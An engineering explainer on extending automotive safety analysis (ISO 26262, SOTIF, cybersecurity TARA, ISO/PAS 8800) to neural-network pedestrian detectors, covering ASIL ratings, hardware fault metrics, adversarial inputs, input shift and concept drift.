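# Adding adversarial robustness and drift metrics to automotive safety analysis

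## What car safety analysis measures and what it misses in a neural network

Engineers use automotive safety analysis to work out how a car's electrical and electronic systems could injure people and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Most of it follows ISO 26262, a functional safety standard for road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Under that standard, a carmaker counts how often hardware parts break, estimates what share of those failures the car detects in time, and controls design errors through a disciplined development process.

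A neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, can cause harm even when no part has failed and the code has no mistakes. Someone may deliberately alter an input to make the network give a wrong answer, and adversarial robustness is how well the network withstands such alterations. The world may also change after training until the network's answers no longer fit it, which engineers call drift. Both can be measured, but adding these measurements to an analysis that starts from broken parts is harder, because hardware engineers count failures per hour while machine-learning engineers count errors on a set of test images.

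One example of a neural network in a car is a pedestrian detector that triggers automatic emergency braking. It takes images from a camera behind the windscreen and marks each person it finds with a box and a confidence score. When the score passes a threshold and the box lies in the car's path, a controller applies the brakes. A human driver remains in charge and can also brake. The system can hurt people by missing a pedestrian, or by braking hard when no one is in the way and a lorry is close behind.

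### From a hazard to a safety goal

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that functional safety concerns unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, where a malfunction is a failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. Functional safety does not cover whether the intended behaviour is itself safe. ISO 26262 is not law in the European Union or the United States, but a manufacturer facing a product-liability claim has good reason to show that it followed the standard.

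The analysis starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction, identify the driving situations where each malfunction might hurt someone, and rate every resulting hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often the car is in that driving situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes how well an ordinary driver could prevent the harm.

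The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously developers must work on the function. Schildbach adds the ratings to find the level. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means ASIL C, 8 means ASIL B and 7 means ASIL A. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a team rates the event "the car fails to brake for a pedestrian crossing a town street". A fatal injury is possible, so severity is S3. The situation is common but not constant, so the team picks E3 for exposure. Most drivers who are watching the road would brake by themselves, which suggests C2 for controllability. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) illustrates C2 as a hazard that 90 to 99% of drivers can avert. The ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL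 B. They are illustrative, and real teams argue over such ratings. In a car with no attentive driver, controllability rises to C3 and the same event becomes ASIL C, which is why Schildbach expects highly automated vehicles to receive high ASILs.

None of the three ratings measures how likely the malfunction is. Exposure depends on roads and driving, and the event above would get the same ASIL whether the detector failed once a century or once a day. The analysis accounts for likelihood later, through the hardware figures, which matters a lot for a component whose failures are not hardware failures.

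The team derives a safety goal from each hazardous event, for instance that the car shall not fail to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Requirements under the goal inherit its ASIL, down to individual chips and pieces of software, and an element that serves several goals takes the highest level among them. Engineers may lower the level if two sufficiently independent elements can each meet the requirement alone.

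### Counting hardware faults

Engineers trace a safety goal to individual parts in two directions. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the parts. For each part, the engineer lists the ways it can fail and traces each one to its effect on the car. An FMEDA adds to each line a failure rate and the share of failures that diagnostics catch. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on tools for building safety arguments, says the purpose of an FMEDA is to compute hardware metrics.

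A fault tree starts with the violation of a safety goal and works backward to the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must occur together. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (Nabarun Das and Bill Taylor, In Compliance Magazine, 2016) analyzes a small warning-lamp circuit. The warning does not appear if a resistor fails open, a capacitor shorts, or both lamps burn out. Using the tree to combine the failure rates of the parts gives 5.061 FIT for the whole circuit, where one FIT ("failure in time") is one failure per billion hours of operation.

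The standard's arithmetic depends on sorting faults by how they reach the safety goal:

- A *single-point fault* violates the safety goal directly, and no safety mechanism guards against it.
- A *residual fault* is the part of a dangerous fault that gets past the safety mechanism meant to catch it.
- A *latent fault* does no harm alone and stays hidden until a second fault joins it. A dead monitor is the usual case.

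Write λ for the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and add a subscript for the rate of each class. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) and the latent-fault metric (LFM) are then

SPFM = 1 − (λ_single-point + λ_residual) / λ

LFM = 1 − λ_latent / (λ − λ_single-point − λ_residual)

The SPFM is the share of all failures that cannot violate the goal by themselves. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* gives an equivalent formula with safe faults and multiple-point faults in the numerator. A failed monitor therefore does not lower the SPFM, and the LFM is used to account for it.

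The third figure is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF). If P is the probability that random hardware failures violate the safety goal at some time in an operating life of T hours, then

PMHF = P / T

The SPFM and LFM are relative values, in effect average coverages, while the PMHF is an absolute failure rate (Atsushi Sakurai, In Compliance Magazine, 2017). A design can do well on one kind of metric and badly on the other.

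The PMHF limits below come from Das and Taylor. The SPFM targets appear in an engineer's blog post, *SG- Safety Goal*, and the LFM targets in working notes titled *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*. The chip maker Renesas gives the same ASIL D figures for LFM and PMHF.

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | 60% | 80% | 90% |
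| PMHF, upper limit | 100 FIT (10⁻⁷ per hour) | 100 FIT (10⁻⁷ per hour) | 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ per hour) |

At ASIL B the targets are recommendations. Part 5 of the standard, which covers hardware, indicates this by putting the letter B in parentheses (ISO, 2018).

Das and Taylor use a motor-driver chip with a failure rate of 28 FIT and a safety mechanism that catches 90% of those failures. This example uses the same two numbers for the processor that runs the pedestrian detector. The second line, for the processor's monitor, uses illustrative values.

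| Part | Failure mode | Rate | Caught by | Coverage | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Stops delivering detections | 28 FIT | Monitor | 90% | 2.8 FIT residual |
| Monitor | Stops checking the processor | 10 FIT | Start-up test | 90% | 1.0 FIT latent |

The total rate is 38 FIT. The SPFM is 1 − 2.8/38, or 92.6%. The LFM is 1 − 1.0/35.2, or 97.2%. The PMHF is close to 2.8 FIT, because cases where the monitor fails undetected and the processor then fails too add only about 0.0002 FIT. That figure comes from Das and Taylor's formula, with their typical vehicle life of 9,500 operating hours. In their example of a steering system, 99.98% of the driver chip's failure probability came from faults that the safety mechanism did not catch.

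This hardware meets every target for ASIL B. It would fail ASIL C because its single-point fault metric is 92.6% and the target is 97%, even though its PMHF is a small fraction of the limit. To meet the 97% target, the monitor's coverage of the processor would have to rise from 90% to about 96%. A real FMEDA has hundreds of lines like these, and the metrics are calculated by summing over all of them.

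How far to trust the result depends partly on where the rates come from. Das and Taylor warn that component data vary widely, and that analysts tend to believe events are independent when they have drawn them as separate boxes. They also say that systematic failures, such as those in deterministic software, do not fit this kind of probability model at all. This last warning applies to neural networks.

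### A perfect score and a missed pedestrian

Even a car whose hardware has an SPFM and LFM of 100% and a PMHF of almost zero can fail to brake for a pedestrian. Suppose a woman in a dark coat steps out from behind a van with the low sun behind her. The processor does every calculation correctly, but the network produces a confidence score of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5, so the car does not brake. The same image would produce the same score after a restart or on a new chip, because no hardware has failed.

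The FMEDA has no line for this error, because no part has a failure mode that corresponds to it. A hardware fault is a change in the machine, such as a transistor that stops working, and it is reasonable to model the time of that change as random. The network's error has been present since the end of training. It is a fixed response to a certain set of images, so the number of misses per hour depends on how often the car encounters those images. If the car is driven in a different city, the miss rate changes, but every failure rate λ in the FMEDA stays the same.

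Diagnostics and redundancy are the two remedies that raise the hardware metrics, but in their usual form they do little against a neural network's errors. A monitor that checks the processor's arithmetic will find it correct, and a second processor running the same network will produce the same wrong output. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* explains that in systematic failures generally, both redundant elements would show the same faulty behaviour, and only a change to the design, the process or the function removes the problem.

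The metrics do measure what they were designed to measure. ISO states in the scope of Part 5 that the document "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems). Becker and colleagues likewise say that functional safety concerns failures, and that designing for safe operation when nothing has failed is a separate matter. It is therefore a mistake to treat a good PMHF as evidence about the whole braking function.

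ISO 26262 arguably already has a place for repeatable errors, because software errors are repeatable too. Schildbach notes that software does not fail randomly and that its errors usually come from wrong requirements or coding bugs. Under the standard, software developers write a specification, refine it step by step, and verify each step against the one before, rather than using a failure rate. The amount of checking depends on the ASIL.

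Car safety analysis needs a specification, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) showed early on that a trained network does not have one in the required sense. It has only a training set, which is necessarily incomplete. Training does not count as verification either, because it only produces a model that fits the training set as well as the model and the learning algorithm allow. The task itself is also hard to specify. Salay and his colleagues ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" They think it likely that no complete one exists, since people learn such categories partly from examples. Partial specifications are still possible. For example, if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, a developer can use that fact to filter out false detections.

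Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 75 software techniques listed in the standard's first edition. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units, and about 40% of those 34 do not apply to machine-learning components. For example, a rule against reusing variable names has no counterpart in a neural network. Other techniques carry over unchanged, including fault injection, in which testers deliberately damage connections or weights and observe the result. Code walk-throughs would need adapting, because a reader cannot follow a network's weights like the steps of a program.

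Their analysis looks too optimistic in concluding that the existing failure analysis applies to machine learning. They argue that faults in machine learning can only raise the error rate, and that the outcome is always an incorrect output for some input, which is how most software fails anyway. This describes the failure correctly, but an FMEDA line needs a rate and a coverage figure, and a fault tree needs events whose probabilities the analyst can combine. The analyst has none of these figures for a network's incorrect outputs unless somebody measures how often such outputs occur and under what conditions.

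They also propose redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them exposes a likely error. Schildbach is less hopeful about redundancy in software, and cites experiments in which independent teams writing the same program tended to make the same errors. Analysts should test whether two networks miss different pedestrians, not assume it when drawing an AND gate.

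### How four documents divide the work

Standards bodies have since addressed much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned. Its two central concepts are functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. A *functional insufficiency* is a limit of specification or performance that can cause a hazard, such as the detector's weakness with dark figures against a bright background. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance in the driving scene that makes that weakness lead to hazardous behaviour, such as the low sun behind the woman in the dark coat. In a car that drives mostly under cloud, the insufficiency may have no effect for months.

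ISO 21448 covers the detector because it applies to functions that rely on sensors and processing algorithms to perceive their surroundings, including emergency intervention systems. Some teams apply the two standards separately. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, written for low-speed autonomous vehicles running its open-source software, has one hazard analysis for malfunctions under ISO 26262 and another for insufficiencies under ISO 21448.

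ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO published with the engineering society SAE International in 2021, covers cybersecurity. Its method, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), rates attacks by impact and feasibility. An attacker chooses when and how to attack, so failure rates from past breakdowns are of little use for predicting the next attack.

The newest of the four is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a less settled kind of document than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 runs to 172 pages, and ISO's catalogue already lists it as "to be revised". It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies of AI elements in the vehicle. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, adding a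 causal model of where those insufficiencies come from. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers an engine controller that uses AI to tune its own performance.

The document has clauses on deriving safety requirements for AI systems, data, testing, safety analysis, and measures during operation, including field data and retraining. One annex compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning, much as Salay and colleagues did, and another lists typical performance metrics. Hazard and risk analysis are outside the document's scope and stay at vehicle level, under the older standards. ISO states in the introduction that the range of applications and the pace of the technology rule out detailed requirements on process or product characteristics. The document focuses on principles for a project-specific assurance argument, so each manufacturer has to justify its own numbers.

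Attacks on perception fit this division badly. Schildbach called security "largely orthogonal" to the other two concerns and concluded that engineers could tackle it independently. That is plausible for a stolen key or a forged software update. But a jacket pattern that hides its wearer from the detector falls under both ISO/SAE 21434, because an attacker designed it, and ISO 21448, because it exploits a functional insufficiency without anyone touching the car. Each team may leave the jacket to the other if the security team looks only at networks and software and the safety team looks only at natural conditions.

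### Four ways for a correct detector to go wrong

The four ways have different causes and need different measurements, so it helps to use a distinct term for each. Let x be an image and y its correct answer, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

An *adversarial input* is an x that somebody has deliberately altered, digitally or in the physical scene, so that the model gives a wrong output. The jacket is a physical example, and a small change to the pixel values between camera and processor would be a digital one. The correct answer is still "pedestrian" in both cases. Because the attacker searches for alterations that work, a low error rate on ordinary images is weak evidence of how the detector will perform under attack.

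A *natural disturbance*, such as rain on the lens or motion blur on a rough road, also degrades the image without changing the correct answer, but it is unintentional. How often disturbances occur doesn't depend on the detector's weaknesses, so it is reasonable to speak of their probability.

*Input shift*, also called covariate shift, is a change in the distribution of images, P(x), while P(y | x), the correct answer given the image, stays the same. It is a property of the whole stream of images and cannot be seen in any single one. Suppose a manufacturer trains the detector on summer footage from southern cities and then sells the car in the far north, where people wear hooded coats and walk past banks of snow for five months of the year. A person in a hooded coat is a pedestrian in both places, but hooded coats appear far more often in the north than in the training footage, so if the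 detector was poor at recognizing people in them, its miss rate rises. A wet autumn can produce an input shift made up entirely of natural disturbances.

*Concept drift*, in the strict sense, is a change over time in P(y | x), so the same image now has a different correct answer. Suppose the braking function at first treats electric scooter riders as vehicles, and the manufacturer later decides to count them as pedestrians because their injuries are similar. The output that used to be correct for an image of a scooter rider is now wrong. Such changes are rare for a pedestrian detector because the definition of a pedestrian hardly changes. They are more likely for a network that reads road signs, since an authority can give an old marking a new meaning. Many automotive texts use "concept drift" for any change after training, including northern winter conditions, so readers have to check which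 meaning a text uses.

Researchers still don't know much about how much harm these changes do in traffic. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of the research, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) list dataset shifts, concept shifts and out-of-domain data among the factors whose specific effect on safety remains unclear. Further training on new data is the obvious remedy, but it changes the network's weights, which in their view makes the earlier proofs and validations obsolete. A manufacturer that retrains its detector to recognise people in hooded coats therefore has to show again that it recognises everyone else.

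## Adding adversarial inputs and drift to the hazard analysis

Engineers can cover adversarial inputs and drift with the existing kind of hazard analysis. A pedestrian whom the car fails to detect is in the same danger whether the cause is a patterned jacket, an unfamiliar winter coat or a broken processor. However, including adversarial inputs and drift lengthens the list of causes and makes some of the ratings harder to justify.

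The team first defines the item, which is the system that carries out a vehicle-level function. The item also determines where ISO 26262 applies, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains. For the pedestrian detector, a sensible item consists of the camera, the network, the brake controller and the brakes. If the team includes only the network, it will find errors but no hazards, because a misplaced box on an image can cause harm only when the controller acts on it.

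To account for drift, the team should also record in the definition where and when it collected the training images, what it counts as a pedestrian, and the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the function is meant to work. The team will need this record to tell later what has changed.

### From a wrong output to a safety goal

The next step is to list the ways the network can be wrong. The detector can miss a person (a false negative), report a person who is not there (a false positive), assign the wrong class, or put the bounding box in the wrong place. To find the causes of these errors, engineers at Bosch work from a list of "safety concerns", properties peculiar to deep networks that could undermine safety. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) applies this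 approach to automated driving.

Most single errors lead to no hazard. At 50 km/h, with a camera that takes 20 images a second, the car moves about 0.7 metres between images, so one missed detection hardly matters. Twenty misses in a row leave 14 metres less for braking. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, therefore requires a pedestrian detector to correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. The developer has to choose N for the particular car.

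Burton also notes that later processing can filter out sporadic errors, while consecutive ones are harder to detect. Adversarial inputs and drift can both cause consecutive errors, because a patterned jacket or a hooded coat stays in view as the car approaches. If a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in single images and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the same pedestrian in twenty consecutive images is 10⁻²⁰. But if one kind of coat causes all the misses, the probability could be close to the share of people who wear it.

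Tracing the errors forward gives two hazardous events for the braking function. Failing to brake for a pedestrian on a town street keeps its rating of S3, E3 and C2, which is ASIL B. For hard braking with a lorry close behind, the team might choose S2, E3 and C3, reasoning that the lorry driver has almost no time to react. The sum is again 8, which gives ASIL B. The safety goals are that the car shall not fail to brake for a pedestrian in its path and shall not brake hard without cause. Attackers and winter belong in the analysis of what could violate these goals, not in the goals themselves.

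### A joint workflow for safety and security

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combine HARA with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 (TARA). They assume a car at Level 3 or above on SAE International's scale of driving automation, where the car drives itself in some conditions and the human need not watch the road. Their workflow has six steps:

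1. Define one item for both analyses. Theirs is a perception module that receives camera images and passes a list of objects, or a map of labelled image regions, to the planning module.
2. Analyse functions and assets. The safety analysis asks how each weakness of the network could degrade the function. The security analysis lists assets, which are things whose compromise could cause damage. The authors define six and keep three: the integrity of sensor data, the network's behaviour and the perception outputs.
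3. Identify hazards and threat scenarios. A threat scenario describes an attacker, a means of attack, a vulnerability and an expected outcome.
4. Assess the risks, using severity, exposure and controllability in HARA, and impact and feasibility in TARA.
5. Classify the results as an ASIL in HARA and as a low, medium or high risk in TARA.
6. Decide what to do. HARA ends in safety goals, and TARA ends in a decision to reduce or accept each risk.

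They apply the steps to five limitations of neural networks. Lack of generalization means poor performance on data unlike the training data. Lack of robustness means altered inputs, including deliberate attacks, cause errors. The other limitations are lack of efficiency (the network needs a lot of computing power and may produce its output late), lack of explainability, and lack of plausibility, as when a network detects, with high confidence, a pedestrian floating in the air.

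In the HARA, the hazard from lack of generalization is that the network fails to detect an object in unseen conditions, causing a collision. The severity is fatal injury, and the resulting goal is reliable detection in diverse and unseen driving scenarios. For lack of robustness, the hazard is that a crafted input causes a crash or a missed detection. Controllability is C3 because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to take over. The goal is robustness against adversarial manipulation of the sensor inputs or the surroundings.

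The TARA contains five scenarios for these two limitations:

| Limitation | Threat scenario | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | An unseen object makes the model fail | Medium: rare input | High | Data augmentation, out-of-distribution detection |
| Generalization | Data shift leads to a detection failure | Medium: rare input | High | Uncertainty estimation, retraining |
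| Robustness | An attacker places a crafted object in the scene | Medium: physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
| Robustness | An attacker uploads manipulated images into the training data | High: easy injection | High | Monitoring of dataset integrity |
| Robustness | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

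This is a worked demonstration, and nobody has validated it as a method. Pavlitska and colleagues say they assigned the risk levels by their own judgment, without incident data or a panel of experts, and they call this inherently subjective. Other teams can reuse the steps and the scenarios, but they should rate the risks themselves. The existing ratings would not help them much in setting priorities, since all five are High.

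Data shift is also an odd entry in a threat analysis, because no attacker causes a northern winter and so there is no attack feasibility to rate. The authors fill the feasibility column with "rare input", which describes frequency. Concept drift is not among the five limitations. A smaller inconsistency is that the authors set aside the training pipeline as an asset the limitations do not directly affect, but then include an attack on the training data.

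A safety goal such as "ensure robustness" is hard to use as a top-level goal, because robustness is a property that a model can have to any degree. By contrast, an engineer can tell whether a car failed to brake for a pedestrian. Robustness fits better one level down, as a requirement with a numerical target that supports the braking goal.

### When the attacker chooses the moment

Suppose a team rates the patterned jacket in the HARA. Schildbach describes exposure as running from "almost never" to "very frequently". One engineer picks E1 because hardly anybody wears such a jacket. With S3 and C2 the sum is 6, which needs no ASIL. For the same jacket and car, a colleague picks E4 because an attacker could wear it every day, which gives 9 and ASIL C.

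Exposure describes the driving situation, here a pedestrian crossing a town street, but both engineers are rating the jacket, which is one reason the detector might fail in that situation. The HARA rating excludes the likelihood of the failure, so the event stays at E3 and ASIL B, with the jacket as a cause.

That answer is weaker when the driving situation is rare. A low exposure rating lowers the ASIL because a random failure is unlikely to coincide with a rare situation, but an attacker can arrange the coincidence. For example, an attacker could hang a printed figure from a motorway bridge above a steep, wet descent and wait until a lorry is close behind the target car. With S3, E2 and C3, the event gets ASIL B. If the team assumed that the attacker could produce the situation at will, it would choose E4, and the event would get ASIL D.

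TARA avoids this problem because feasibility measures how hard an attack is to carry out. If someone publishes a working jacket pattern that anyone can print, feasibility rises immediately, even though traffic has not changed. But TARA produces a risk level rather than an ASIL, so it does not set how rigorously developers must work under ISO 26262. The treatment decision can also be to accept the risk. Pavlitska and colleagues do this, with monitoring, for delays in the network's output. They cite Ghosh and colleagues, who applied TARA to perception, including attacks on traffic signs, and Grosse and Alahi, who rated attacks by exposure and severity without performing a complete TARA.

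A team can also do both analyses and reconcile them. In *SaSeVAL* (2021), a method for validating systems that are critical for both safety and security, engineers start with a HARA. They then describe attacks that could violate its safety goals, and tests must show that the security controls prevent any violation. For the jacket, the HARA provides the safety goal and ASIL B, and the TARA provides a judgment of how easily someone could make and wear it. The test is whether the car brakes for the wearer.

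Doing both analyses takes more work, and the workflow of Pavlitska and colleagues has no rule for turning a High risk into an ASIL. Doing both still looks like the best choice for adversarial inputs, because each method is then used only for its intended purpose. The safety and security teams must at least agree on how bad the crash is. If the safety team rates it S3 and the security team rates its impact as medium, one of the ratings is wrong.

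Natural disturbances and drift can stay in the safety analysis, since nobody times them to cause harm. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a malfunction, mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk (*Risk Management Core*, 2023), so the team can use familiar scales. The German car industry association's guide (VDA, 2025) likewise covers HARA, SOTIF and TARA in separate chapters.

### Extending the FMEA

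Once the goals are set, the analyst needs to connect each cause to a countermeasure and to evidence that the countermeasure works. Burton does this with an analysis similar to an FMEA. Each row starts with a class of error, followed by the insufficiency in the network and the cause of that insufficiency. It then lists a measure taken during development and a measure taken during operation, each with its own metric.

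In the table below, the rows on robustness and distributional shift use Burton's wording. The row on concept drift is an addition, and it covers electric scooter riders, whom the manufacturer decided after training to count as pedestrians.

| Error class | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure | Metric | Operation-time measure | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | Lack of robustness | Minor changes to the inputs | Adversarial training | Adversarial and perturbation robustness | Robustness certificates | Certifiable perturbation strength |
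| False positives | Lack of generalization | Distributional shift | N/A | N/A | Out of distribution detection | Diagnostic coverage |
| False negatives | Outdated definition of a pedestrian | Scooter riders now count as pedestrians | Relabel the affected images and retrain | Miss rate for scooter riders on relabelled test images | Regular review of the definition by the manufacturer | Time from the new definition to updated cars |

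Adversarial training trains the network on altered images paired with the correct answers. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the output for a given image. It helps against small pixel changes, but the jacket changes a large patch of the image by a large amount and may fall far outside the guarantee. An analyst should therefore give the jacket its own row, with tests on physical patterns as the metric.

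Out-of-distribution detection checks at run time whether an image is unlike the training data. Its diagnostic coverage is the share of hazardous errors that it catches. Burton's row on shift covers only false positives. A missed pedestrian in a hooded coat is the more dangerous error in the northern winter, so the analyst also needs a false-negative row for shift. Burton has a similar row for false negatives caused by lack of generalization. Its design-time measure is a balanced training set, and its operation-time measure is a comparison with sensor data. Burton suggests using radar to find areas of an image where the camera network may have missed someone.

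The "N/A" under design-time measures for shift is also too pessimistic for changes the manufacturer can foresee. A company that plans to sell cars in the far north can collect winter footage there first. Burton's entry is reasonable for changes that nobody foresaw.

The scooter row has no automatic on-board check because no obvious candidate exists. Images of scooter riders look the same as before, so an out-of-distribution detector would have nothing unusual to detect, and a second sensor would only confirm that a scooter is there. Only people who know about the new definition can find this error.

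Burton also recommends working backward from dangerous failures found in testing, tracing each one to its causes and adding the findings to the table. He tells analysts to look for factors that weaken the countermeasures, such as a shortage of training images for some class of object. For example, a balanced training set is a poor countermeasure for wheelchair users if the company has only forty images of them.

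### What STPA adds for drift

An FMEA is poorly suited to drift, because drift can occur while every component in the car is unchanged since the day of sale. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from how a system is controlled rather than from its components. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm explain that analysts model the controllers, actuators, sensors, human operators and surroundings, and look for unsafe control actions. The analysts then derive constraints that would prevent those actions and write scenarios showing how the actions could occur.

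For automatic braking, the unsafe control actions include failing to brake for a person in the car's path, braking when no one is there, braking too late and releasing the brakes too soon. An FMEA would find most of these. STPA becomes more useful when the analyst draws a larger control loop that includes the manufacturer's engineers, who learn about the network's performance from cars on the road and control the network by deciding when to retrain it.

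An analyst can then ask how that loop could fail, and find constraints that would not come naturally from a table of component failures. For example, the sales department might open a northern market without telling the people who maintain the training data. This scenario leads to a constraint that the company shall not sell the car in a region before testing the detector on images from that region in all seasons. Attentive drivers might also brake for the pedestrians whom the detector misses, so that no crash occurs, the manufacturer receives no report and the engineers conclude that the network is fine. To prevent this, the cars would have to record cases where the driver braked and the detector found nobody.

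STPA does not replace the other methods. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, included an ASIL assessment, an FMEA and an STPA of one lane-centering system in its *functional safety assessment automated lane centering alc system appendices*.

Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of the requirements such an analysis can produce, for a module that decides whether a car is inside its operational design domain. The module must check its sensors every ten minutes and recalibrate or switch to other sensors if the GPS position is off by more than 10 metres. If the estimated position deviates from the map by more than 3 metres within 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less. The car must also fetch new map data at least once every 24 hours.

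The authors offer these figures as a proof of concept. "Drift" in their requirements mostly means a sensor reading or position estimate moving away from the true value, which is neither input shift nor concept drift. The map requirement is the closest match, since it covers cases where the world has changed but the car's stored map has not. The requirement to slow down also needs its own hazard analysis, because the feature is meant for motorways, and a car that drops to 10 km/h in fast traffic could cause the kind of collision the requirement is supposed to prevent.

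### A hazard without an ASIL

Engineers call the rating below ASIL A "QM", for quality management. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* explains that a team writes safety goals only for hazardous events that are not rated QM. A QM event therefore has no safety goal and no safety requirements derived from one. Abbaspour and colleagues wrote their paper to dispute the conclusion some engineers draw from this, that a QM component cannot be dangerous.

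Their case is a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself and offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The authors rate the event S2, E2 and C2 in the HARA, which gives QM. They then assess the same feature under ISO 21448, where exposure plays no part in the first decision. Severity and controllability are both above zero, so the team must estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion, the level of risk judged tolerable. (The paper states this condition with "and" in some places and with "or" in others. Its worked example uses "and".)

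The example shows that a QM rating does not establish that a risk is acceptable under ISO 21448. It does not show that the feature is too dangerous, because the authors only assume that the estimated risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. Their HARA rating may also be too lenient. They say that drivers might not know where hands-off driving is allowed, and a driver who does not know that the feature is being used where it is not allowed may be slow to correct it. That would support C3, and the table in their paper gives ASIL A for S2, E2 and C3. Some hazards that a HARA seems to miss may have been rated QM only because the ratings were too optimistic.

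Drift makes a QM rating even less secure, because exposure can change after the analysis. In the same table, moving from E2 to E3 changes the hands-off event from QM to ASIL A. A carmaker could cause that change just by selling the car in a country where more ordinary roads run beside motorways and look like them. Exposure can also change for the pedestrian detector. Where snow covers the pavements for five months, people walk in the road, so a situation that was E2 in the south may be E3 in the north. Input shift can therefore both raise the network's error rate and make the original HARA out of date.

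### What an assessor looks for

An assessor is an independent reviewer who checks the team's safety work. In an analysis that includes a neural network, the following mistakes are worth looking for:

- The team has counted a protection before building it. ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate the item without its internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains. If a rating is low because "the out-of-distribution detector will notice", the team may go on to develop that detector with too little rigour.
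- Situations are so narrow that each looks rare. A pedestrian in a dark coat, at sunset, beside a van, in a northern town might be E1, and at S3 and C2 that means QM. The low sun and the coat are triggering conditions for the detector's weakness. They should not shrink the exposure rating for pedestrians crossing town streets.
- A merged goal has lost its highest ASIL. Teams may combine similar safety goals, but the combined goal must take the highest level among them. It is easy to get this wrong when a hazard from drift joins an older goal with a lower rating.
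- QM events have vanished from the records. The US standard UL 4600, which deals with autonomous products, requires developers to document hazards, and *Risk Management Core* notes that a hazard log lets a team keep monitoring them through the product's life. If a QM event is missing from the log, nobody will rate it again when the car enters a new market.
- A countermeasure does not match its cause. Out-of-distribution detection is no answer to a changed definition of a pedestrian, and more winter footage will not stop an attacker.
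- Feasibility ratings have no date and no stated evidence. "Medium: physical access" may have been fair when the team wrote it, but the reviewer needs to know what the team knew about published attacks at that time and who will check the rating again.

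## Deriving a numerical target for the model from the vehicle's safety goal

The hazard analysis gives the pedestrian detector a safety goal and an ASIL, but neither is an error rate. Suppose an engineer finds that the network misses 8% of the pedestrians in single test images. She can't tell from the ASIL B rating whether 8% is good enough. The team has to decide how much risk it will tolerate for the whole car and then work out how much of that risk the network may contribute.

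In ISO 21448's terms, the calculation starts from the acceptance criterion for the vehicle, such as one death in a hundred million hours of driving. It ends with a *validation target*, a measurable value that serves as evidence that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as a miss rate of at most 10% on a given kind of test image. Deriving the target from the criterion takes several divisions and a model of how individual errors add up to a failure to brake. Regulators disagree about whether to set a numerical criterion for the vehicle.

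### The dispute over a number at the top

In September 2026 China announced a project for an international standard on AI safety in cars. According to the broadcaster CRI's report *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), Chinese and American experts lead the project jointly, and specialists from Germany, France and Japan take part. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said its main aim is to establish quantitative indicators for AI safety. He cited a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

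Whether this rate is acceptable depends on what counts as an incident, which Li did not define. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, one incident per 10,000 hours means ten incidents a day. That would be a nuisance if the cars pulled over because the model was uncertain, but unacceptable if they failed to detect pedestrians. The rate is also a thousand times the hourly limit for dangerous hardware failures at ASIL B, so it can hardly refer to the same kind of event.

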